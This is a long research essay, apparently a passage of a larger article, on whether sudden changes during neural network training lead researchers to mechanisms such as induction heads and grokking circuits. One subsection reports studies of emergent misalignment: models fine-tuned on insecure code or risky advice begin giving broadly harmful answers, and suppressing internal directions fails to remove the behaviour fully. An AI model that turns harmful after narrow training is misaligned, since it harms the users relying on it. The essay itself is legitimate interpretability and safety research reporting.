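All 50 of the permutation runs memorised first and generalised late, so that pattern doesn't depend on a particular random seed. But Chughtai and colleagues found that the representations a network learned, their number and the order in which it learned them all varied between seeds or training settings. They conclude that their results support only weak universality, where networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways, and not strong universality, where similarly trained networks learn the same circuits. They also conclude that studying one network isn't enough to understand the others.

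Barez and colleagues cite van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who compared language model training runs with different seeds. Abilities generally emerged at similar stages and internal representations developed consistently, but some runs differed substantially. A forecast based on one run could therefore be badly wrong about another, even if both used the same architecture and data.

Averaging runs that change at different times can also make a sudden change look gradual. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy, the first at step 10,000, the next at step 11,000 and so on, their average rises by ten percentage points every 1,000 steps. Researchers need to plot the runs individually, or align them by when each one jumped before averaging.

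The same variation between runs can also help test a mechanism. If induction heads produce the gain in in-context learning, the gain should come unusually late in runs where the heads form unusually late. A shared training schedule could make the two coincide in one run, but it couldn't easily explain why their timing varies together across runs with the same schedule. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't make this comparison, though they did shift the timing by changing the architecture.

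### What can researchers infer from a jump?

If a continuous measure of a behaviour jumps in several separate runs, researchers can reasonably conclude that something affecting the behaviour changed quickly, or that a slower process reached the point where it began to affect the behaviour. This justifies looking inside the network around the time of the jump. But the jump doesn't show which algorithm the network learned, or whether a single mechanism is responsible.

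To find out when a mechanism formed, researchers have to measure its parts at earlier checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did with the key frequencies. To identify the algorithm, they need a test that gives different results for each candidate. Clock and pizza networks both add correctly, so more ordinary test sums won't distinguish them. Keeping only one circle does distinguish them, because the pizza algorithm then fails when the two numbers differ by certain amounts, while the clock algorithm doesn't. Settling the dispute over permutations requires the same kind of test.

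To show that the mechanism caused the jump, an experiment has to change when the mechanism can form, as the smeared-key experiment did for induction heads. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head after training shows only that the trained model depends on it.

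## Have other sudden changes led to mechanisms?

Induction heads and the Fourier algorithm are famous partly because the research succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often a sudden change leads to a mechanism. In most of the other abrupt changes researchers have studied, they found something inside the network that also changed, but they rarely explained how it produces the behaviour.

### Attention that follows grammar

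The closest parallel to induction heads comes from BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT with three random seeds. Each time, the loss dropped steeply between roughly steps 20,000 and 30,000.

Two changes happened during this drop. First, some heads began to attend from each word to its grammatical neighbours. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. The researchers call this pattern syntactic attention structure. It spiked and levelled off while the loss was still falling. Then the model's accuracy jumped on BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

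Chen and colleagues located both changes with a formula instead of judging the curves by eye. For a measurement f and an interval Δ, the break is the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This is the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. The changes also appeared in continuous measures, so a cutoff in the scoring didn't create them.

The attention pattern itself was already familiar, because other researchers had found such heads in a fully trained BERT in 2019. It was unclear whether the pattern mattered, and across seeds, the models with more of it were no better at language. Chen and colleagues therefore used the sudden change to test a structure that they already knew about. They added a penalty to the loss:

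L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

Here γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
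| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When the penalty discouraged the pattern throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. But on BLiMP, where guessing would score 50%, the model without the pattern kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. They acknowledge that this model eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty is also imprecise, since it discourages attention to these neighbours even for purposes unrelated to grammar.

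Suppressing the pattern for only 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly afterwards. It also slightly lowered the loss, though this advantage faded in longer runs. The researchers think that a competing strategy, which appears at around step 6,000 when the penalty is on, benefits from the head start. If they kept the penalty on well past that point, the attention pattern never spiked. Removing it while the competing strategy was forming produced the worst models. Because these results depend on when the penalty was removed, they could not have been found by studying only a finished model.

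Even so, the account covers only where the heads attend. It doesn't explain what they copy or how later layers use that information to prefer a grammatical sentence, so Machamer and colleagues would call it a mechanism sketch.

### Finding stages without knowing what will change

Chen and colleagues knew which pattern to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted to find changes without knowing the pattern in advance. They used the local learning coefficient, which depends on how freely the weights can vary near their current values without raising the loss.

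We can picture each setting of the weights as a place in a landscape, with the loss as its height. A long valley has a lower coefficient than a round bowl because the weights can change in some directions along the valley floor without raising the loss, whereas every direction from the bottom of the bowl leads uphill.

The formal definition counts the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

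V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. For two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, the region becomes a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = ½. If the loss is w₁⁴, the valley floor is flatter still and λ = ¼. A high coefficient means that the network needs many of its weights to be just right, so researchers also read it as a measure of complexity.

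Nobody can calculate this volume for millions of weights, so Hoogland and colleagues instead sampled slightly altered copies of the network at each checkpoint and measured how much the loss rose on average. The definition assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is usually untrue in the middle of training, but their estimates were still stable.

They applied the method to a two-layer language model without MLP layers, which had about three million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing, then looked for what had changed in each stage:

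| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | Nothing that the researchers could identify |

The stages are meaningful, and training with other seeds gave similar ones. But the researchers worked out what happened in each stage using tests largely from earlier work on induction heads. They used the coefficient to decide when to look, and the circuit they found in this model was one that Elhage and colleagues had already described.

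A second, smaller model gives better evidence that the coefficient can reveal changes a loss curve doesn't show. This transformer was given pairs of inputs and outputs and trained to predict the next output by fitting a straight-line relationship to the examples. It had learned to do this by step 40,000. After that, its predictions on typical inputs kept improving, but the coefficient fell markedly. When Hoogland and colleagues looked for a reason, they found that many of the weights in the model's final normalisation step had gone to zero, and that the model had become worse at handling unusually large inputs. The loss on ordinary data didn't show that weakness. The collapse of these weights is a change inside the model, though it isn't a circuit, and the researchers only conjecture that it explains part of the fall in the coefficient.

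Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to show that the geometry causes the changes, despite the word "drives" in their title. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far matched the coefficient to known events only after training, and haven't shown that it can predict a change in advance.

### A circuit for matching brackets

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), calculates a separate coefficient for each attention head in the same kind of two-layer language model. It also measures the coefficient on particular kinds of text.

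Heads with different functions had differently shaped curves over training, and a standard clustering method sorted the curves into groups that matched those functions. Induction heads had low coefficients, as expected for heads that follow a simple rule. Multigram heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps between them, had higher coefficients. The model's two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text but different ones on computer code. Ablations confirmed that the head with the higher coefficient on code did more to predict repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

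The method also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that they say nobody had identified before. They suspected that heads would lose some of what they had learned about simple sequences once the heads began to work together on harder ones. A one-layer model can predict only simple sequences, so they measured each head's coefficient against that model's predictions. Part-way through training, the coefficients of the multigram heads in the first layer fell. This was surprising because ablations showed that these heads were still mainly involved in predicting multigrams. The heads may have stopped making some of the predictions themselves and begun to pass information to the second layer.

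To test this, the researchers chose a second-layer head that specialises in closing brackets and replaced only the signal it received from the first-layer multigram heads. This raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting at the point in training where the coefficients had suggested a change of role. The effect on brackets that weren't nested was small by the end of training. The second-layer heads also began to read more strongly from the first-layer heads at about the time of the suggested change.

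This is the best example of researchers using measurements taken during training to find an unknown circuit. They found it by following a gradual divergence between two sets of curves, rather than a jump in the loss or in any ability, and they needed a good guess about what the divergence meant. The account is less complete than the one for induction heads, since it identifies which heads work together but not how their weights match an opening bracket to the right closing one.

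### What happens during a plateau?

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied what a network does during the long flat stretch before its loss suddenly drops. They used tasks simple enough that they knew what a correct network should do. In the main task, the network copies the first number in a list, then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For the list 3, 5, 16, the right output is 3, 8, 4. The transformer had one layer and one attention head. It trained on new random lists at every step, so unlike a network that groks, it had no fixed set of examples to memorise.

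During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly and then mostly repeated a single number for the rest of the output. Its internal vectors at the later output positions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). Meanwhile, the network was slowly learning where to attend. Between steps 50 and 150, the share of attention on the correct inputs rose noticeably, though the loss barely fell.

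Gopalani and Hu then found that multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by ten during training shortened the plateau, while cutting it to a half or a fifth lengthened it. They also trained new networks in which some of the weights already had their final values. Supplying the final attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau almost completely, but supplying the final MLP layer didn't, so the bottleneck was learning where to attend.

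That is strong causal evidence, but getting it requires knowing the right attention pattern in advance, and researchers rarely do for a language model. Gopalani and Hu also found similar near-parallel vectors early in the training of real models. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements don't show that slow attention learning causes the similarity in large models, and Gopalani and Hu don't explain why attention is slow to learn.

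*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a partial answer for a related task, in which the next symbol depends on several symbols before it. Solutions that use only some of those symbols are near-stationary points, where the gradient is almost zero. A network that reaches one of these solutions therefore changes very slowly and stays near it for a while. Barez and colleagues describe a similar sequence in models that learn facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw the attention circuits for recalling facts form during a plateau, before performance improved rapidly.

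### Is emergent misalignment a circuit or a direction?

Abrupt changes can also happen during fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a small dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task produces broad bad behaviour.

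Turner and colleagues (2025) then reproduced the effect in a deliberately minimal setting and reported a sharp transition inside the model. They froze the model's own weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to one of its weight matrices W:

Wx + b(a · x)

The adapter computes one number, a · x, from its input and adds the fixed vector b multiplied by that number. Whatever it learns, it can only push the model's activations along the direction of b. If researchers train a single adapter and find that misalignment depends on one direction, the set-up has partly guaranteed that result.

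Finding the same direction in models that became misaligned in different ways would be more informative. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models converge on similar representations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found an exception in a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own misalignment direction made it behave better, but removing a direction taken from another copy of the same base model, trained on insecure code, made it behave worse.

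Other experiments suggest that no single direction fully accounts for misalignment, even within one model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which used artificial tasks, pushing a model along one direction easily induced misalignment, but pushing it the opposite way only partly removed the misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised a chosen set of internal features during fine-tuning. This suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other directions in the same layer.

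The best-supported internal change is therefore one or more directions, not a circuit. Researchers can use a direction to alter the behaviour, but a mechanistic account would also have to identify the components that write to it and explain how later layers turn it into a harmful answer.

The change may not be sudden. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and reproduced the misalignment. They also repeated Turner's test for an internal transition, which looks for moments when the adapter's weights change direction sharply. They found one around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the rise in harmful answers. When they trained the model further on good advice and then on bad advice again, the weights changed direction sharply many times, whether the model was getting better or worse.

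This failure to replicate is useful but not conclusive. Rao and colleagues studied only one base model. They measured the turn in a run with a single rank-1 adapter, but measured harmful answers in a different run, with larger adapters throughout the model. They also counted an answer as misaligned only if another language model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. Such cutoffs can make a steady change look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for other scores.

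Rao and colleagues also found an artefact that could mislead researchers studying sudden changes in fine-tuning. An apparently lasting change in their model came largely from the length of the training examples. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and further bad advice couldn't make it misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned a second time.

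*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined seven fine-tuning runs in which models became misaligned. At the last checkpoint before they became misaligned, the models had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average, with a range from 75% to 100%. Learning the narrow task and becoming broadly misaligned are therefore at least partly separate events. But each run lasted only 40 steps and had few checkpoints, so the runs can't show how abruptly the misalignment appeared.

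### Changes without a known mechanism

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, described a change that involves a whole language model. They summarised the vectors at each layer with two numbers: how easily a document's vectors can be distinguished from those of other documents, and how many directions the vectors within a document vary in. In eight trained models, documents followed similar paths through the layers and settled in the same small region of a plot of these two numbers. In most of 156 networks with random weights, the paths drifted towards the edges of the plot.

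Song and colleagues interpret the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition from drifting to settling. Pythia is a real language model, so the result isn't limited to toy tasks. But we can't tell from two numbers that summarise every token in a document which heads or layers are responsible. The result describes a phenomenon that researchers could now try to explain.

Olsson and colleagues list several things they couldn't explain in their own models. Besides the induction head whose removal had the opposite effect from removing the others, there was a spike in the loss of a six-layer model, and some larger models had heads that attended like induction heads but made the attended token less likely. The spike may have no interesting mechanism behind it, since similar-looking spikes in networks that grok can come from rounding errors and the optimiser's reaction to them, not from anything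 the network has learned.

Unexplained changes like these probably outnumber the ones in the literature. A researcher who sees a jump and finds nothing behind it has little to publish, so any list of published cases will make sudden changes look more productive than they are. Here are the cases above, with the two main ones for comparison:

| Change | What researchers found inside | How they tested it | What came first |
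|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in in-context learning | Induction heads | Changed when the heads could form; removed them | Heads published first; order of discovery uncertain |
| Late generalisation on modular addition | Fourier algorithm | Removed frequencies | Behaviour |
| Gain in BERT's grammar | Attention to grammatical neighbours | Discouraged it for all or part of training | Attention pattern |
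| Stages in the local learning coefficient | Induction circuit; collapsed normalisation weights | Matched the timing only | Induction circuit; for the collapse, the change in the coefficient |
| Diverging coefficients of separate heads | Heads that cooperate on nested brackets | Replaced the signal between them | Change in the coefficients |
| Plateau and drop on sums of neighbouring numbers | Slow learning of where to attend | Strengthened, weakened or supplied the attention | Behaviour |
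| Emergent misalignment | One or more directions | Added or removed directions; blocked features | Behaviour |
| Shift in Pythia's geometry | No specific component | None | Change in geometry |
| Loss spike in a six-layer model | Nothing identified | None | Spike |

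## What made these two discoveries succeed?

Few other sudden changes in training have led researchers to a mechanism as complete as the induction circuit or the Fourier algorithm. Neel Nanda later wrote that he had "semi-accidentally" chosen a good problem in grokking. Other people already cared about it, and the small model and clean task made reverse engineering unusually easy.

In both cases, a sudden change gave researchers checkpoints to compare, and they could measure the behaviour with one number. A small model showed the behaviour, and some other model or checkpoint lacked it. The researchers also had suitable mathematics, a task they understood and easy ways to alter the network.

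Both inquiries had nearly all of these advantages and both succeeded, so comparing them can't show which advantages mattered. Researchers studying a circuit in an ordinary language model succeeded without at least one of the advantages, which is evidence that it isn't necessary. A study of a microprocessor failed despite having at least one, which is evidence that it isn't sufficient.

### Tracing a circuit in a finished model

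In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The team, mostly from Redwood Research, studied the fully trained model, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They chose this task because it makes linguistic sense and a simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that appears twice and output the other.

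They measured the model's success by the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

They developed a method called path patching to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence and on a matching one with three unrelated names, which has no single right answer. Then they reran the ordinary sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the other run, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct route from that head to the final scores. If the logit difference fell, that route had been carrying useful information about the names.

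Working backwards from the output, the researchers first found name mover heads, which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it. Other heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Earlier heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Some of these are induction heads, which here signal a repeated name instead of predicting the next token. The full circuit has 26 heads. Some are backups that copy the name only when researchers disable the regular name movers, and a few make the right answer less likely.

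The account is incomplete. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task if they remove all the MLP layers after the first. One of the researchers later scrambled the attention heads that the account treats as irrelevant, while leaving the MLP layers alone, and about half of the logit difference remained.

The team also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the model picks the name that appears only once, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. With that sentence added, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. This supports the account, but the simple rule gives no answer when both names appear twice, and the model still ranked the right name higher about three-quarters of the time. A forum post, *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper’s algorithm isn’t*, raises the same difficulty.

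Even so, the researchers identified many of the parts and how they work together without looking at any earlier checkpoints. The ability may well have appeared suddenly during training, but they didn't need to know whether it had. Finding a circuit therefore doesn't require observing a phase change.

### A chip with every wire visible

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, and knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

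They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only some of the games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs might be part of an adder, a circuit for adding numbers, that the other games don't use when they start, so calling it a Donkey Kong transistor could be misleading.

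Other methods also found patterns in the chip's activity, but didn't reveal the processor's basic cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked out the chip's clock signal.

Jonas and Kording had complete access to a system much smaller than GPT-2, could intervene on it easily, and had a yes-or-no measure of each behaviour. These advantages weren't enough, even together.

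They explain that starting a game uses many computations at once. If the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step, removing transistors might have been more informative. They also thought researchers might find an adder if they understood binary numbers well and could control the adder's inputs. The modular addition network comes close to this easier case, since it only adds and researchers can test it on every possible pair of numbers. However, Nanda and colleagues didn't know in advance how the network encoded its numbers.

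### Which advantages mattered?

The four cases compare as follows:

| Advantage | Induction heads | Fourier algorithm | Indirect object circuit | Microprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change with checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Not used | No |
| Behaviour as one number | In-context learning score | Test loss | Logit difference | Whether a game starts |
| Small system | Two layers, no MLP layers | One layer | No, 12 layers | 3,510 transistors |
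| Comparison without the behaviour | One-layer model | Memorising checkpoints | Sentences with three names | No |
| Suitable mathematics | New framework | Fourier transform | New patching method | Only standard neuroscience methods |
| Understood task | Repeated random tokens | All possible sums | Simple rule for names | Deliberately ignored |
| Cheap interventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Nearly complete in small models | Nearly complete | Partial circuit | No useful account |

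A sudden change isn't sufficient either. Olsson and colleagues cite multi-digit addition as an ability that can appear abruptly, but offer no mechanism for it. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the scoring method can create such jumps in arithmetic, so in some cases there may be no new mechanism to find. The loss spike in one of the six-layer models also remains unexplained.

Having one number made every experiment easier to judge, but researchers could still be measuring the wrong thing. For example, the jump in the in-context learning score turned out to be mainly a gain in copying.

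Researchers found the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, so finding a circuit doesn't require a tiny model. But model size seems to affect how completely researchers can explain a circuit. They could follow the arithmetic of a two-layer attention-only model from input to output, whereas the explanation of the indirect object circuit doesn't extend to the individual weights. Nanda thinks people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model than the modular addition network.

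The one-layer comparison was more useful for linking induction heads to in-context learning than for finding the heads. For the indirect object circuit, the researchers compared sentences instead of models, and the results depended heavily on which sentences they chose. In early experiments, they disabled heads by replacing their output with its average over ordinary sentences of the same kind. Removing the heads that detect a repeated name then wrongly seemed to do little, because the average still contained the information that some name appeared twice, though not which one. Averaging over sentences with three different names removed that information.

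Nanda and colleagues used an existing tool, the Fourier transform, but ready-made tools aren't necessary. Elhage and colleagues worked out their own way of expanding a transformer's weights, and Wang and colleagues developed path patching. Ready-made tools also aren't enough to establish what a network is doing. Everyone who studied networks that combine permutations could use group theory, but one team explained the networks in terms of matrices and another in terms of cosets.

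The clearest difference between the three successes and the failure with the chip is that researchers could isolate a single computation in the successes. Repeated random tokens test a model's copying because its knowledge of English doesn't help predict them. The addition network performs only one task, and the sentences with names differ in only a few controlled ways. But one failure can't prove that isolation mattered, and the successful researchers also studied very different systems from the chip, with different methods.

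It also helps to recognise some of the parts. Wang and colleagues knew about induction heads and previous-token heads before they found both in their circuit. The attention pattern in BERT and most of the stages that Hoogland and colleagues identified also involved structures that others had already described. A component is therefore harder to find the first time, and a list of known circuits makes the search look easier than it was at the start.

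### Does the study of behaviour have to come first?

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that neuroscientists should usually analyse a behaviour in detail before looking for the circuit behind it. Disabling some neurons can show that a behaviour depends on them, but it doesn't explain what they compute. The neuroscientist David Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

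Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in complete darkness. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of detectors, each of which responds when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear a time Δ earlier, the signals meet at the detector whose left path takes Δ longer. The detector that responds most indicates the direction. Decades later, experiments largely confirmed this model in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anatomy and recordings would have produced such a rich explanation if nobody had first worked out what the owl needed to compute.

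They make a similar criticism of the microprocessor study. It used ten seconds of activity while nobody was playing, and it tested no hypothesis about the games. An engineer would first ask how the figures on the screen move and respond to the joystick, then look for the parts of the chip that produce this behavior.

Better descriptions of the games might help to explain how a particular game works, but not necessarily how the processor works. The same adder can serve all three games, and much of what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall is in the program rather than the wiring. Such descriptions could even lead researchers to look again for parts that belong to a single game.

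Modular addition is a stronger counterexample to the idea that behaviour reveals the algorithm. Researchers knew the correct answer to every sum, yet nobody on the project had guessed the Fourier algorithm before studying the network. Other networks give the same answers using the pizza algorithm instead. Krakauer and colleagues report a similar case in biology, in which gerbils and barn owls use different algorithms to locate sounds. They accept that work on neurons should feed back into theories of behaviour.

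Their argument works better for deciding what a mechanism should explain. Induction heads looked like the source of in-context learning in general until researchers separated copying from few-shot learning, which greatly narrowed the claim about what the heads did. Correcting that claim required looking more closely at behaviour, not just studying the heads' weights in more detail.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe how researchers can get from a behaviour to a mechanism by breaking down what a system does into simpler operations (decomposition) and finding the part that performs each one (localisation). The indirect object circuit fits this description well, because the rule has three steps and each step has a corresponding group of heads.

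A network may not divide up the way researchers expect. In the modular addition network, attention heads and MLP neurons share the work of multiplication. The backup name movers show that removing a part can change what the other parts do, so the loss of performance after an ablation isn't necessarily that part's normal contribution. Localisation is still useful, but researchers may have to change their list of operations after they look inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this sort of research as iterative, with experiments and theories informing each other. That description fits both discoveries better than a fixed rule about whether behaviour or mechanism comes first.

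### Can training history explain a network's structure?

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, argues that researchers pay too much attention to finished models. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she compares this to explaining an animal's traits without considering evolution. Some structures inside a network may be like the human tailbone, left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer useful.

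In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes image-classifying networks in which some neurons respond strongly to just one kind of image, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, even though researchers might assume from the neurons' strong responses that the network needs them.

Ablating a neuron in the finished network doesn't solve this problem. Other parts may have come to depend on the neuron, and ablating it gives them inputs unlike any they received in training. Performance may then fall for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's supposed role.

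Saphra also describes a case from her own work where the finished models were ambiguous. Her team trained text classifiers with different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. The clusters might have been different final solutions, or one might have contained models that hadn't finished moving to the other. The team could tell only by checking earlier points in training. Some models moved to the better cluster, while others became more firmly settled in the one they had started in.

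Nanda takes nearly the opposite view. He told AXRP that the core aim of mechanistic interpretability is to understand a single checkpoint. The grokking work is good evidence for starting there, since the researchers found the key frequencies in the finished network and then traced them through training.

But Nanda also expected some networks to contain vestigial parts that only their training history could explain, though he knew of no concrete example at the time. Function vector heads may be a partial example, because many of them began as induction heads and still score fairly high for induction. That history may help explain why ablations based on induction scores were hard to interpret. However, researchers separated the two kinds of head by ablating finished models, so they needed to study both the training history and the finished models.

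The disagreement is limited, because Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions and that researchers can establish some simple facts from a finished model alone. She proposes repeating an analysis at several checkpoints, which takes little extra work if the checkpoints are available. But companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and researchers even more rarely have more than one training run of a large model. Public collections such as Pythia make this work possible, as Barez and colleagues note, but they cover only some of the models people want to understand.

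In June 2026, Saphra and several co-authors made a broader version of the argument in *Position* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026). They point out that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint. An account of the training process could apply to every model the process produces. They propose three signs of progress: predicting a model's properties from its training set-up, adjusting training while it is under way, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces the desired result. They add that someone could do all three by trial and error without understanding why the procedure works.

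Aoyama and colleagues used batch size and context length to predict roughly when induction heads would form, even in large models whose circuits nobody has fully worked out. Researchers understand the Fourier algorithm in the finished addition network in much more detail, but they still can't reliably predict when a particular run will generalise. Saphra is right that explaining how training produced a mechanism takes separate evidence from explaining how the mechanism works.

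### Do we only remember the easy cases?

Researchers choose what to study partly by what they expect to be able to explain. While working on indirect objects, Redwood's team used *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics* to ask the public for more behaviours to investigate. The team wanted tasks that occur in ordinary training text, that GPT-2 small already handles and that a simple rule can mostly solve. Ideally, a short program could supply the expected answer. Induction and forming acronyms were the best matches on the team's list.

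The Redwood researchers picked a crisp task because its steps were more likely to correspond to distinct parts of the network. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about searching for lost keys where the light is best, and warned that the task was probably unrepresentative of what a language model does. Many behaviours may instead come from a large number of weak rules acting together.

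Success then attracts more work on the same task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to indirect objects in GPT-2 small because the task had "the right shape": the model's success was easy to score, the sentences varied in controlled ways, and there was already a literature on the circuit for comparison. These are sensible reasons, but they also mean that the number of papers can grow without an increase in the variety of behaviours researchers can explain.

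When researchers choose projects for their advantages, it is hard to learn from the successes which advantages mattered. Suppose five advantages are each present in half of all possible projects, independently. Only one project in 32 has all five. If researchers attempt only those projects, every success will have all five advantages, even if just one of them matters. Failures would help show which ones matter, but researchers publish few of them.

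Choosing simple cases doesn't make the mechanisms less real. Biologists also choose organisms that are easy to study, and a discovery in a simple system can apply elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in tiny models, and Olsson and colleagues then found heads that behaved the same way in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Redwood chose GPT-2 partly to see whether mechanistic interpretability could work at all in a real language model. Selection is a problem mainly when people use the successes to estimate how often the method will work on behaviours that weren't chosen for their simplicity.

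Nanda similarly values his own result as proof that researchers can reverse engineer a non-trivial algorithm they didn't expect, but thinks people overrate both the algorithm and what it implies about language models. The techniques were specific to modular addition and Fourier analysis, and grokking itself needs the right amount of data and a lot of repeated training. Nanda also thought researchers had little more to learn from small algorithmic tasks. He has since described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems it can test on current models.

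A fairer test would start with a list of sudden changes chosen before anyone knew whether they had a mechanism to find. Researchers would put similar effort into explaining abilities that improved smoothly, and would report every failure. If they could explain a larger share of the sudden changes than of the smooth improvements, that would be evidence that sudden changes help researchers find mechanisms, and not just that people remember the successes. Hoogland and colleagues took a small step in this direction by dividing training into stages first and then reporting one stage in which they could identify nothing new.

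Studying training can also lead researchers to tasks they might otherwise pass over. Redwood's team listed closing brackets among the behaviours it was less excited about. Two years later, other researchers found the circuit for nested brackets by tracking the heads' learning coefficients during training.
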